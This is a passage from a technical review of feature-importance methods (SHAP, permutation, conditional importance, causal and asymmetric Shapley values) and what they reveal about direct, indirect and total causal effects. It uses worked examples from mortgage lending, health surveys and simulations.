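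The two effects come from the denial rate, μ, among applicants with a given race, given finances and a given type of neighborhood:

direct effect = average of μ(Black, finances) − μ(white, finances), with finances drawn from white applicants

indirect effect = average of μ(Black, finances drawn from Black applicants) − μ(Black, finances drawn from white applicants)

Both formulas compare applicants from similar neighborhoods. The first changes race while keeping the same distribution of finances, and the second changes only that distribution.

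These differences are causal effects only if, after accounting for neighborhood, no hidden factor influences both race and denial or both race and finances. Every type of neighborhood must also include applicants of both races, and the formulas require their finances to overlap. Rajamanickam places neighborhood before race in the graph, but notes that residential segregation could make neighborhood a mediator. The indirect effect would then be larger and the direct effect smaller.

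Rajamanickam also writes that hidden factors, such as inherited wealth, may affect both finances and denial. The proof doesn't allow for such factors. It replaces the denial rate that would result from *setting* someone's finances with the rate among people who *have* those finances. In general, these rates are equal only if no hidden factor affects both finances and denial.

An invented example shows how wrong the formulas can be. Suppose that neither race nor finances affects denial. A hidden factor, present in half of the applicants of each race, raises the probability of denial from 5% to 25%. The probability of financial strain is 0.1, plus 0.4 for Black applicants, plus 0.4 for applicants with the hidden factor. The formulas give an indirect effect of 3.8 points and a direct effect of −3.8 points, although both are really zero. Financial strain is a collider because race and the hidden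 factor both affect it. Among applicants under strain, 83% of white applicants have the hidden factor, compared with 64% of Black applicants.

If the hidden factor lowered the probability of denial from 25% to 5% instead, the signs would reverse, and the formulas would indicate direct discrimination where there was none. The estimate of 1.9 is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on direct discrimination, although the paper calls it one.

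Rajamanickam imputed credit scores from interest rates for approved loans and from the lenders' stated reasons for denied ones. Credit score, a supposed mediator, therefore contains information about the loan decision, which can distort both the SHAP values and the effect estimates.

### Are 0.8 and 1.9 comparable?

Rajamanickam doesn't say how the figure of 0.8 summarizes the SHAP values of individual applicants. The choice matters because Black applicants make up only 7.5% of the data. Suppose a model adds exactly 1.9 percentage points to the predicted risk of every Black applicant, with no interactions. Three reasonable summaries of the same SHAP values are:

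| Summary | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute value over all applicants | 0.26 |
| Mean value among Black applicants | 1.76 |
| Difference between the Black and white means | 1.90 |

The first, the usual importance score, is small because the baseline already reflects a mostly white population, so race hardly changes the prediction for most applicants. Under the same assumption, a mean absolute value of 0.8 across all applicants would imply that the classifier adds 5.7 points for Black applicants, three times the estimated direct effect. A mean of 0.8 among Black applicants would imply only 0.9 points. The published figure could therefore be above or below the direct effect once both are on the same scale.

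Rajamanickam attributes the gap between the SHAP value of 0.8 and the direct effect of 1.9 to the financial variables absorbing the indirect effect. That can explain why the SHAP value is below the *total* effect of 7.9, but not why it is below the direct effect, which is estimated with finances already held fixed. The gap could also come from the use of different models. The effect estimates rely on logistic regression and the SHAP value on boosted trees, which may have given some of race's credit to the neighborhood's minority share, on average 58% for Black and 27% for white applicants. The interval for the direct effect is also wide enough to include 0.8.

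The study shows why a small SHAP value for race isn't evidence of a small racial disparity. The observed gap is 7.5 points, and a model can reproduce much of it through finances. It is uncertain how much of the gap is direct. In Rajamanickam's sensitivity analysis, a hidden common cause of race and denial could remove the direct effect if its risk ratio with each were 1.68. For the lower end of the interval, the same formula gives a risk ratio of about 1.1.

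### Knowledge, attitudes and background in health surveys

In health surveys, even the causal order of the variables is often uncertain. Lasong, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, surveyed 414 women at three clinics and asked whether they had ever used contraception. They fitted a random forest and a logistic regression to data from the 387 women with complete answers. The table compares selected predictors. An odds ratio above 1 means the odds of having used contraception rise with the predictor when the other predictors are held fixed.

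| Predictor | Possible values | Rank by impurity importance | Score | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0 to 6 | 1 | 30.0 | 1.53 per point |
| Knowledge | 0 to 6 | 2 | 24.7 | 1.05 per point (p = 0.64) |
| Education above primary | yes or no | 3 | 9.4 | 2.72 |
| Age group | three groups | 4 | 9.0 | 0.97 (p = 0.91) |
| Information mainly from a health worker | yes or no | 5 | 8.7 | 2.07 |
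| At least one child | yes or no | 10 | 4.6 | 2.95 |

Lasong and colleagues suggest that knowledge ranks second because it matters in combination with other factors, such as a positive attitude, and that their regression couldn't detect this. This is possible. The forest separated users from non-users better than the regression did (area under the curve of 0.865 versus 0.727, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). That suggests some interaction or nonlinear effect, but not necessarily one involving knowledge, and the study didn't test for one.

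A simpler explanation is that impurity importance is biased toward variables with many possible cut points. Attitude, knowledge and age group are the only predictors in the forest with more than two values, and they rank first, second and fourth. Knowledge and age group have odds ratios close to 1. The importance of knowledge is 2.6 times that of education, a gap similar to the one between useless predictors in Louppe's simulation. This bias probably doesn't fully explain attitude's rank, since its odds ratio of 1.53 per point multiplies the odds by about 13 over the full scale. Adding a random column with the same values as the knowledge score would show how much of knowledge's 24.7 is noise.

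Having a child ranks low for a different reason. About 90% of the women had children, so a split on this variable separates only a small group. For the same difference in contraceptive use, this split reduces impurity less than half as much as a split on education, which divides the women 72 to 28. A variable strongly associated with the outcome can therefore rank low because most people have the same value.

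None of this shows whether knowledge or attitudes cause contraceptive use. Interviewers measured both in 2023, but a woman may have first used contraception years earlier. She may know where an IUD goes because she has had one. Lasong and colleagues warn that attitudes may likewise become more positive after use. If so, the two top-ranked predictors are partly consequences of the outcome, like the variable that dominated the forest in Vowels's simulation. The paper nevertheless names attitude change as a priority for programs, which makes sense only if attitudes affect use.

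The regression doesn't rank the variables by total effect either. If education improves attitudes, and attitudes increase use, the odds ratio of 2.72 leaves out that part of education's effect because the model holds attitudes fixed. If attitudes are instead a consequence of use, holding them fixed distorts the estimate. The correct variables to hold fixed depend on the causal order, which a survey at a single point in time doesn't record.

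Zeleke, Belachew and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence, associated factors, and machine learning–based prediction of infertility among married women*, surveyed 829 women in Ethiopia, 105 of whom reported infertility. Occupation and education ranked among the most important predictors in their forest, but education was not significant in the adjusted regression. This would be expected if education affected infertility only through variables such as occupation. The same pattern could also arise if education merely stood in for an unmeasured cause, or if its four categories gave it an advantage when the forest chose splits.

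Smoking ranked lower in the forest but had an adjusted odds ratio of 6.80, with a wide interval of 2.60 to 17.50. Only 33 women had ever smoked, which limits smoking's importance score and the precision of the estimate. Some women may also have started smoking after they had trouble conceiving.

Zeleke and colleagues caution that importance reflects prediction, not causation. They also conclude that agreement between the forest and the regression strengthens confidence in the factors they identified. This agreement makes it less likely that the findings are an artifact of one model. But both models use the same answers from the same women, so reverse causation or an omitted common cause would affect both.

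## Can conditional importance isolate the direct causes?

Unlike the forests' impurity scores, the regressions in the health surveys held the other predictors fixed. Conditional importance is an attempt to do the same for forests by counting only the information that a variable adds to all the others. In the X → M → Y ← W system, M and W add such information and X does not. A conditional score can therefore identify direct causes if the table contains every direct cause, measured without error, and no consequences of the outcome. Even then, the size of the score is a poor guide to the strength of an effect, and it misses the total effect of a fully mediated cause.

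### Shuffling within groups

Ordinary permutation breaks a variable's links to the other predictors as well as to the outcome, which can inflate the scores of correlated variables. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposes shuffling a variable only among cases that are alike on the other predictors. In its example, hospitals with higher rates of complications after surgery also have higher death rates. This association disappears among patients who are equally ill, so the complication rate should get little conditional importance when severity of illness is included as a predictor.

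With many continuous predictors, few cases are exactly alike. The method therefore forms groups from the cut points that each tree has already chosen:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on the cases it was not trained on.
2. Take every cut point that the tree uses on the conditioning variables and extend it across the whole data set. This divides the cases into a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle the variable of interest within each cell and measure the accuracy again.
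4. Record the loss of accuracy and average it over all trees.

An analyst can condition on all the other predictors or only on those related to the variable of interest. In their simulation, Strobl and colleagues conditioned on the predictors whose correlation with that variable was at least 0.2. Four predictors had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Another four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0. Ordinary permutation gave the correlated group scores that were much too high. Conditional permutation gave the strong predictors in both groups nearly equal scores, but the scores of correlated predictors with small or zero coefficients were still too high, especially when K, the number of candidate predictors at each split, was small.

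Strobl and colleagues suggest that this happens because trees split on the correlated variables more often and earlier. The grid may also contribute, since it contains only variables that the tree has used. Suppose a tree in the coin-flip system splits only once, on X. It has no cut point on M, so the conditional method shuffles X across all cases, as ordinary permutation does, and X scores 0.205 in squared error under both methods.

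Later versions, including a 2020 revision by Debeer and Strobl, select the conditioning variables by p-value. Wies, Miltenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, point out that the selection may then depend on sample size and that the method works only with particular forest software.

### Replacement values and refitting

Other methods don't need the trees' cut points. *Conditional feature importance* replaces each value of a variable with a random draw from its distribution given the other predictors, and measures how much the error rises.

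*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) studies a simple way to make these draws. The analyst predicts the variable from the other predictors, shuffles the prediction errors across cases, and adds them back to the predictions. This assumes that the errors have the same distribution whatever values the other predictors take, which is true for normally distributed data but not for a binary mediator. In the coin-flip system, it could add an error of 0.9 to a prediction of 0.9 and produce M = 1.8. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package with several samplers, including a forest-based one that can handle categorical variables.

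The alternative, known as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), is to refit the model without the variable, as in the earlier leave-one-out scores for the coin-flip system. With that system's ideal model, 0.05 + 0.8M + 0.1W, the three methods give these increases in squared error:

| | M | X | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.320 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.115 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Refitting | 0.058 | 0 | 0.0025 |
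| Direct effect | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total effect | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

A shuffled M differs from the original half the time, and each difference moves the prediction by 0.8. That adds 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 to the squared error. A new M drawn given X differs from the original only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, which adds 0.18 × 0.8² = 0.115.

Refitting without M increases the error half as much as replacing M's values, because the refitted model predicts the average over the values M could take. A replacement value is a second random draw, and its own scatter adds to the error. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the factor is exactly two under squared error, correcting an earlier claim that the two scores are equal.

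In practice, the two can differ by more than this factor because refitting compares two separately trained models, whose errors may not cancel. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that conditional replacement is more robust to errors for a variable that adds nothing to the others, because its score approaches zero if either the model learns not to use the variable or the sampler is accurate. They added an artificial feature, a noisy function of the real ones, to a breast cancer data set, and conditional replacement correctly gave it no importance.

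A worked example by Burk and colleagues shows how refitting can mislead. They simulated 5,000 cases with Y = 2X₁ + X₃ + noise. X₂ had no effect on Y but had a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, and X₄ was pure noise. In a random forest, ordinary permutation gave X₂ a score of 0.15. A conditional version reduced this to 0.004, which was not significantly above zero (p = 0.11). But when they refitted the forest without the noise variable X₄, the loss was only 0.004 but had an adjusted p-value below 10⁻³².

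The likely reason is that ranger's default K is 2 with four predictors but 1 with three, so removing *any* column makes the forest choose its splitting variables at random. Holding K constant would avoid this.

### Does ordinary permutation show total effects?

X's conditional score of zero is correct for its direct effect, but an analyst who relies on it when trying to change Y would miss a cause with a total effect of 0.64. For mediation, the xplainfi package's documentation, *Simulation Settings for Feature Importance Methods*, recommends reading ordinary permutation importance as a measure that "Shows total effects" and conditional importance as one that "Shows direct effects".

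The documentation's own mediation example contradicts the first half. It has two independent causes, named "exposure" and "direct", each with a variance of 1:

mediator = 0.8 × exposure + 0.6 × direct + noise (standard deviation 0.3)

Y = 1.5 × mediator + 0.5 × direct + noise (standard deviation 0.2)

The total effect of exposure is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. But the ideal model is 1.5 × mediator + 0.5 × direct, which ignores exposure, so shuffling exposure doesn't change its predictions. For a linear model, the permutation score is twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance. The conditional score replaces that variance with the part the other predictors don't explain.

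| | Exposure | Direct | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Permutation score | 0 | 0.50 | 4.91 |
| Conditional score | 0 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Both permutation scores reflect the model's coefficients, which here are the direct effects. If permutation measured total effects on this scale, exposure would score 2 × 1.2² = 2.88.

A real forest may give exposure a positive permutation score because it splits on exposure when the mediator is not a candidate. The statement in the documentation may describe this behavior. But this score is spillover, and its size depends on K and tree depth as well as on the causal effect.

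Wies and colleagues' own method can recover the total effects in this example if the analyst knows which variable is the mediator. They developed it for kidney transplants, where an index of donor quality was the second most important predictor of survival in a forest. Better kidneys go to patients with a better prognosis, so the index might score highly partly because it reflects the recipient's age. To check, Wies and colleagues predict the index from the other variables, replace it with the prediction errors, refit the forest and see whether its importance score falls.

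If an analyst does this to the mediator in the example above, the ideal model becomes 1.2 × exposure + 1.4 × direct + 1.5 × (the mediator's own noise). The permutation score of exposure rises from 0 to 2.88, as it should if the score is to reflect the total effect. Doing the same to exposure would leave its score at 0.

### Which score answers which question?

Ewald and colleagues sort importance scores by the kind of dependence they can detect:

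| Question about a variable | Suitable scores |
|---|---|
| Is it associated with the outcome on its own? | the gain from a model with only this variable; ordinary permutation only under strict independence conditions |
| Is it associated with the outcome given all other predictors? | conditional permutation; refitting without the variable |
| Is it associated with the outcome given a chosen set of predictors? | the gain from adding the variable to a model of that set; permutation conditional on that set, under further conditions |

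A non-zero conditional score implies an association given the other predictors, even if the model predicts poorly. A score of zero rules out such an association only if the model predicts the outcome's probabilities as well as possible. For example, a variable that affects only the spread of the outcome can score zero in a model trained on squared error.

None of these questions is about causes. In the coin-flip system, single-variable models reduce the squared error by 0.160 for M, 0.102 for X and 0.0025 for W, so the variables rank in the same order as their total effects. But these reductions would be the same if M caused X and X had no effect.

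Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, proposes working out part of the causal structure by comparing marginal and conditional scores and using correlations and the analyst's judgment. A variable with a high marginal score but a low conditional score is a plausible indirect cause. It could equally be a non-causal correlate, so the analyst has to judge the causal direction.

Ewald and colleagues tested the scores on 10,000 simulated cases in which X₃ affects Y only through X₄. X₃ is random, X₄ is X₃ plus a little noise, and Y = X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ + noise. Two other predictors, X₁ and its near-copy X₂, are unrelated to Y. In a random forest, ordinary permutation importance identified X₄ and X₅ but not the fully mediated cause, X₃. This is further evidence that permutation importance does not reliably measure total effects.

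The conditional scores and refitting identified only X₅. Ewald and colleagues count this as correct because, they say, only X₅ is associated with Y given all the other predictors. But X₄ is also a direct cause, and its own noise affects Y even when X₃ is known, so its conditional association with Y is very small but not zero. With the ideal model, the conditional scores are 4.02 for X₅ and 0.04 for X₄, while their ordinary permutation scores are almost equal, at 4.02 and 4.04. X₄'s conditional score is so low because X₃ nearly determines X₄. An analyst who used conditional scores to find direct causes would miss X₄.

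### What "direct" means in DEDACT

*Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "direct" in another sense. *Direct importance* concerns whether the model uses a variable as an input. *Associative importance* concerns whether the variable carries information that helps the prediction, even if the model never uses it. The paper classifies ordinary permutation as direct and conditional permutation as associative. This is almost the reverse of how the xplainfi documentation labels the same scores, because the documentation's labels refer to the world rather than the model.

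DEDACT connects direct and associative importance. It divides a feature's direct importance according to which variables could supply the same information, and a variable's associative importance according to which features carry its information into the model.

The ideal model of the coin-flip system illustrates both. Shuffling M adds 0.320 to the error. Reconstructing M from X instead adds only 0.115, so X can account for the remaining 0.205 of M's importance. In the other direction, X's associative importance is 0.205, all of which enters the model through M.

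This does not measure mediation, because DEDACT needs no causal graph and both numbers stay the same if M causes X. An example by König and colleagues shows how the language of sources can mislead. A model predicts prostate cancer diagnoses from a biomarker and how much a patient cycles. The recorded diagnoses partly reflect PSA, a blood marker that cycling raises. DEDACT attributes the importance of cycling entirely to PSA, which correctly reveals that PSA has biased the model. But cycling comes first causally, and PSA is the mediator.

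Another weakness of the method is that it draws some inputs separately, which can produce combinations that never occur in the data. König and colleagues tested it only on simulated linear data with normal noise, where sampling is easy.

### When model use matches direct causation

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, state when the variables that a model uses are the direct causes. Their score changes one binary input from 0 to 1, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the change in the prediction over all cases. According to their theorem, this score is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if four conditions hold:

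1. The data are faithful to the causal graph, so no effects happen to cancel.
2. The model reproduces the outcome's true probabilities given the predictors.
3. There are no unobserved variables.
4. No predictor is a consequence of the outcome.

The theorem does not require knowing the causal order among the predictors. This is useful in cases like Cheng and colleagues' example of genes and a protein, where biologists know that gene activity comes before the protein but often don't know which genes affect which others. In the sick-leave example, the causal order of sleep and mood changed their total effects but not their direct effects.

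The second condition is hard for a forest to meet. Cheng and colleagues fitted a random forest and a logistic regression to data from a simulated car insurance network, and both had an accuracy of 98.6%. In this network, repair cost has three direct causes: damage to the car, the car's value and theft. The regression's six highest-ranked inputs all described damage or theft. The forest ranked two levels of accident severity fourth and fifth, and the cost of the other car sixth, though none of these is a direct cause. Two models can be equally accurate while one relies more on variables that are not direct causes.

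Cheng and colleagues also report close to 100% agreement between non-zero scores and direct causes in random graphs without unobserved variables. But their printed formula divides the union of the two sets by the number of direct causes, which can't give less than 100%. If they meant the overlap, the figure drops when the forest misses a direct cause but not when it gives a non-zero score to a variable that isn't one, so a forest that gave every predictor a non-zero score would get 100%.

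Averaging signed changes has another drawback, because a variable that raises the outcome in some people and lowers it in others may score zero. Permutation scores avoid this by squaring the changes. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, show that both ordinary and conditional permutation can be written in terms of squared causal effects within groups of similar cases. For a variable with two values, x and x*, the ordinary score is

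p(x) p(x*) × (average squared effect among cases with x + average squared effect among cases with x*)

For M, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8² + 0.8²) = 0.32, as before.

The result requires that, among cases with the same values on all the other predictors, the variable's value is effectively random and every value can occur. M meets this requirement because the other predictors are X and W, but X doesn't because they include M, which X causes. If an analyst removes M from the table and refits the model, X scores 0.5 × 0.64² = 0.205, which reflects its total effect, but the table then lacks Y's main direct cause. No single table meets the requirement for both X and M, so no single ranking can reflect both total effects.

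### A mediator with measurement error

Surveys and medical tests rarely measure a mediator perfectly. If the recorded M is sometimes wrong, X contains additional information about the true M, and the best predictor of Y uses both X and the recorded M. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that when a direct cause is unobserved, a recorded cause of it and a recorded proxy for it both have non-zero scores. They regard both as acceptable substitutes for the missing variable, which is reasonable for judging whether a model is trustworthy, but it means the scores fail to separate direct from mediated causes.

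The problem can be severe in the coin-flip system. Suppose that errors in recording M are random and unrelated to everything else. The conditional permutation scores for the best predictor are then:

| M values recorded wrongly | Recorded M | X | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.115 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 2% | 0.093 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.019 | 0.109 | 0.005 |

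When M is recorded with 5% error, X scores three times as high as W, which is a direct cause. At 10% error, X and the recorded M are statistically interchangeable, because each agrees with the true M in 90% of cases. Above 10%, X ranks first, even though its effect is fully mediated. These are the scores with unlimited data, so more data would not help.

The attitude score in the contraception survey, for example, came from a short questionnaire. Even if education affected contraceptive use only through attitudes, its conditional importance could be positive, because education would help correct errors in the questionnaire's measurement of attitudes. Recording a continuous mediator in a few broad categories has a similar effect.

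Variables that affect only how another variable is recorded can also receive importance. If some interviewers record more favorable attitudes than others, knowing the interviewer helps interpret the answers, even if the interviewer has no effect on the outcome. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing such a variable with an independence test, since it is independent of the outcome when considered alone. The test would not remove X, because X is associated with Y.

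### Consequences and hidden common causes

Conditioning on the other predictors doesn't remove consequences of the outcome. Suppose the coin-flip table also includes a symptom of Y that matches Y in 95% of cases. The symptom's conditional score is 0.109, while M's falls from 0.115 to 0.016. X still scores zero, so the method excludes the indirect cause here but ranks a consequence first. An analyst who knows when each variable was measured can prevent this by leaving out every variable measured after the outcome.

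Hidden common causes are harder to exclude. Suppose an unmeasured factor U affects both the mediator and the outcome:

M = X + U

Y = M + U + noise

X and U are independent, each with variance 1. Since U equals M − X, the best prediction of Y from M and X is 2M − X. X has a total effect of +1 and a direct effect of zero, but its coefficient in the model is −1 and its conditional score is 1. M is a collider between X and U, so holding M fixed creates an association between X and Y.

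This is one of the false positives that Cheng and colleagues identify. They found the pattern uncommon in random graphs, but random graphs may not be a good guide to real mediators, such as the mortgage applicants' finances. When they instead hid direct causes that had no recorded cause or proxy, the forest's rate of agreement in 40-variable graphs fell from 86% with two hidden causes to 74% with six.

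The xplainfi documentation also describes conditional importance as "Less biased" in an example of confounding. A hidden variable H affects both X₁ and Y, and the table includes a proxy for H. X₁ and an independent predictor each have a direct effect of 1, and the proxy has none. The best available model gives X₁ a coefficient of 1.44 and the proxy 0.44, because both carry information about H.

| | X₁ | Independent predictor | Proxy |
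|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation score | 5.22 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| Conditional score, H hidden | 1.88 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| Conditional score, H in the table | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

With H hidden, the two real causes have nearly equal conditional scores, as well as nearly equal effects, but only because two distortions happen to offset each other. Omitting H inflates the coefficient of X₁, while X₁'s correlation with the proxy reduces the variation that counts toward its score. When H is in the table and the model is correct, X₁ scores only a quarter as much as the independent predictor, despite having the same direct effect.

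### When predictors nearly determine one another

The more closely a mediator follows its cause, the less it contributes on its own. If M agreed with X in 99.7% of cases instead of 90%, its conditional score would be 0.004. W would then rank above M, although M's direct effect is eight times as large as W's. If M and X always agreed, M would score zero and be indistinguishable from X in the data.

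There is also less data for estimating the score. With 1,000 cases and 99% agreement, X and M differ in only about ten cases, and these ten contain all the information about what M adds to X. A forest may not separate them from the rest. If M has the same value throughout a cell, shuffling it there changes nothing, however strong its effect. Conditioning too strictly can therefore hide that effect, although Strobl and colleagues argue that in theory it does no harm.

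Ordinary permutation has the opposite problem, because it relies on predictions for combinations of X and M that rarely occur. Khan and colleagues found that this biases the estimated scores when predictors are highly correlated, and they proposed conditional permutation to reduce the bias.

Whether to prefer the conditional score then depends on the analyst's purpose. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* gives the example of genetic association studies, where neighboring markers are often correlated. High scores for a whole group of markers can help researchers locate the causal variant. Conditioning can shrink the scores of the entire group toward zero, including the causal variant's.

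## What do Shapley methods recover when they are given a causal graph?

Conditional importance gives a fully mediated cause like X a score of zero, and ordinary SHAP values don't depend on the direction of the arrow between X and M. Several Shapley methods take the causal order as an input. If the order is right, they can credit X for its effect through M, and some can separate this from the credit for a direct effect. But the analyst must supply the order, and most of these methods explain a model's prediction, which can depend on variables that don't cause the outcome.

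### Filling in the unknown variables

The usual SHAP formula gives each of the p! orders of revealing the variables the same weight, 1/p!. A more general version allows the weights to differ:

φⱼ = Σ w(π) × [v(j and the variables before it) − v(the variables before j)], summed over all orders π

The weights w(π) add up to 1, and v(S) is still the expected prediction when only the variables in S are known. The variants differ in how they fill in the variables outside S to compute v(S), in which orders get nonzero weight, or in both.

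| Way of filling in | Values for the unknown variables come from |
|---|---|
| Independent | their overall distribution, whatever the known values are |
| Conditional | their distribution among cases with the same known values |
| Causal | their distribution if someone *set* the known variables to these values |

Some software calls the independent version "interventional", although it ignores every causal link between the predictors.

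Take a case with X = M = W = 1 and the ideal model, 0.05 + 0.8M + 0.1W. The model predicts 0.95 for this case and 0.5 on average, so there is 0.45 to divide. W gets 0.05 in every version because it is independent of the other two. The versions divide the remaining 0.40 between X and M differently:

1. **Independent filling in.** Learning X leaves M at its overall average of 0.5, so the prediction doesn't move. Learning M raises it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 in either order. X gets 0 and M gets 0.40.
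2. **Conditional filling in.** M equals 1 in 90% of cases with X = 1. If X comes first, it adds 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.32, and M adds the last 0.08. If M comes first, it adds 0.40 and X adds nothing. On average, X gets 0.16 and M gets 0.24.
3. **Asymmetric Shapley values.** These also use conditional filling in, but only count orders in which X comes before M. X gets 0.32 and M gets 0.08.
4. **Causal Shapley values.** Setting X to 1 makes M equal 1 with probability 0.9, which adds 0.32. Setting M first adds 0.40 and leaves nothing for X. The averages are again 0.16 for X, all of it indirect, and 0.24 for M.

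### Choosing the order

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) proposed the third version in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They dropped the symmetry rule, which requires equal credit for two variables that carry identical information. If one variable completely determines another, an analyst may want to give all the credit to the first. The other rules for Shapley values still hold, so the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

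An analyst can order the variables with root causes first or immediate causes first. In the coin-flip case, putting root causes first gives X 0.32 and M 0.08, while putting immediate causes first gives X 0 and M 0.40, even though the graph is the same. The first ordering measures what X contributes when M is unknown, and the second measures what X adds once M is known.

Frye and colleagues calculated asymmetric Shapley values for a neural network that used 12 census variables to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. They placed the root causes (age, sex, race and native country) before the other eight variables and did not fix the order within either group. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

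To test for discrimination, they reversed the order, putting department choice before gender, and simulated two sets of college admissions. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because men and women applied to different departments. In the second, the rates were 64% and 36%, and unrecorded referrals also favored men. Gender's asymmetric value was close to zero in the first set and clearly positive in the second, although the gaps in admission rates were similar.

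This use resembles conditional importance and shares its weakness. If a hidden factor affected both department choice and admission, gender could receive credit without any effect of its own, as race could in the mortgage data.

### Setting variables instead of observing them

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders and changes v(S) to the expected prediction after intervening to set the variables in S. It also splits each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the prediction when a variable takes its actual value and the distribution of the unknown variables stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when the unknown variables respond.

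In the chain, causal and conditional filling in give the same shares. They differ once X and M are related in some other way. The table gives the shares of X and M, in that order, for the same case and the same model:

| How X and M are related | Independent | Conditional | Asymmetric, root causes first | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X acts on M | 0 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.32 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
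| M acts on X | 0 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0 / 0.40 | 0 / 0.40 |
| A hidden cause acts on both | 0 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0 / 0.40 |
| Each acts on the other | 0 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.16 / 0.24 |

The first two columns never change, because neither method uses the graph. If the arrow runs from M to X, both methods that use the graph correctly give X no credit. Their results differ when X and M have a hidden common cause. The asymmetric method cannot represent a hidden common cause, so it treats X and M symmetrically and credits X with an effect it doesn't have.

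Analysts rarely know the complete causal graph, so the method of Heskes and colleagues requires less information. The analyst sorts the predictors into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the predictors in each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another.

One comparison used an XGBoost model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from seven variables. The causal ordering placed the long-term trend first, season second and the weather variables last. Two days, one in October and one in December, both had temperatures of about 13°C and similar predictions. When missing variables were filled in independently of the known ones, both days got nearly the same explanation, based mostly on temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values gave most of the credit to season. Causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and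 temperature.

Heskes and colleagues consider the causal version the more natural explanation and cite psychological theories of how people assign causes. But they note that people may favor the root cause when events follow one another in time, which would support the asymmetric version. They leave the question of what helps practitioners to future user studies.

Shapley Flow, by Wang and colleagues, assigns credit to the arrows in the causal graph instead of to the variables. In the coin-flip case, the arrow from M to the prediction receives 0.40, and the arrow from X to M receives the part of that credit that began with X. This avoids having to decide whether that part belongs to X or to M.

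Do-Shapley values, by Jung and colleagues, use the outcome instead of the model's prediction, so v(S) is the average of Y after someone sets the variables in S. With the ideal model, they give the same 0.16 and 0.24 as causal Shapley values. The two methods differ when the model isn't ideal or when a hidden cause affects the outcome.

### Should the unknown variables be independent?

Filling in M independently of X pairs X = 1 with M = 0 half the time, although M = 0 in only 10% of real cases with X = 1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum nevertheless defended this method on causal grounds in 2020. As Heskes and colleagues summarize the argument, a model's inputs are distinct from the features in the world, so typing a new value of X into the model doesn't change the input for M. If the goal is to explain the algorithm, setting one input leaves the others at their overall distribution.

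The coin-flip system supports this argument. The ideal model does not use X, so changing the X column never alters a prediction, yet conditional filling in gives X a value of 0.16. This would mislead an auditor who asked which inputs the model uses.

Heskes and colleagues accept the reasoning but want to explain something else. When missing variables are filled in independently of the known ones, a variable gets credit only for its direct effect on the prediction, so a root cause that works entirely through other variables, such as a genetic marker, gets none. The explanation also treats 13°C in December like 13°C in October, although only the December day is warm for the season.

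A second objection is that filling in features independently creates impossible people. In the census data, it can combine "never married" with "husband", as Frye and colleagues point out. A forest will still return a prediction for such a person, but no training case supports it.

Causal filling in can still produce impossible combinations of features. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank where nobody with good credit can fail the credit check. For an applicant who did fail, causal filling in fixes the check as failed and draws the credit rating independently of that result, because credit is upstream of the check. Half the draws pair good credit with a failed check, and the expected outcome for that pair is undefined.

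Janzing's argument is conclusive for questions about the algorithm, but it doesn't establish that the result describes causes in the world. Nor does Heskes and colleagues' reply show that causal filling in describes the algorithm. A lender might need both methods, Janzing's to find out whether its model uses a protected attribute and causal filling in to see how that attribute affects the decision through income and debt.

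### Genes with disease stage as the mediator

In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested the asymmetric method on a random forest, using data on relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Adding genes to a clinical model often improves its predictions very little. They argue that this makes genes look unimportant when part of their effect passes through the stage of the disease.

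They fitted a forest that treats the 500 gene-expression variables separately from the others, using 676 patients for training and 169 for testing. They measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing. The full model reached 0.754 and a model without genes 0.731, a difference of only 0.023. Shapley values instead divide the whole 0.254 above guessing:

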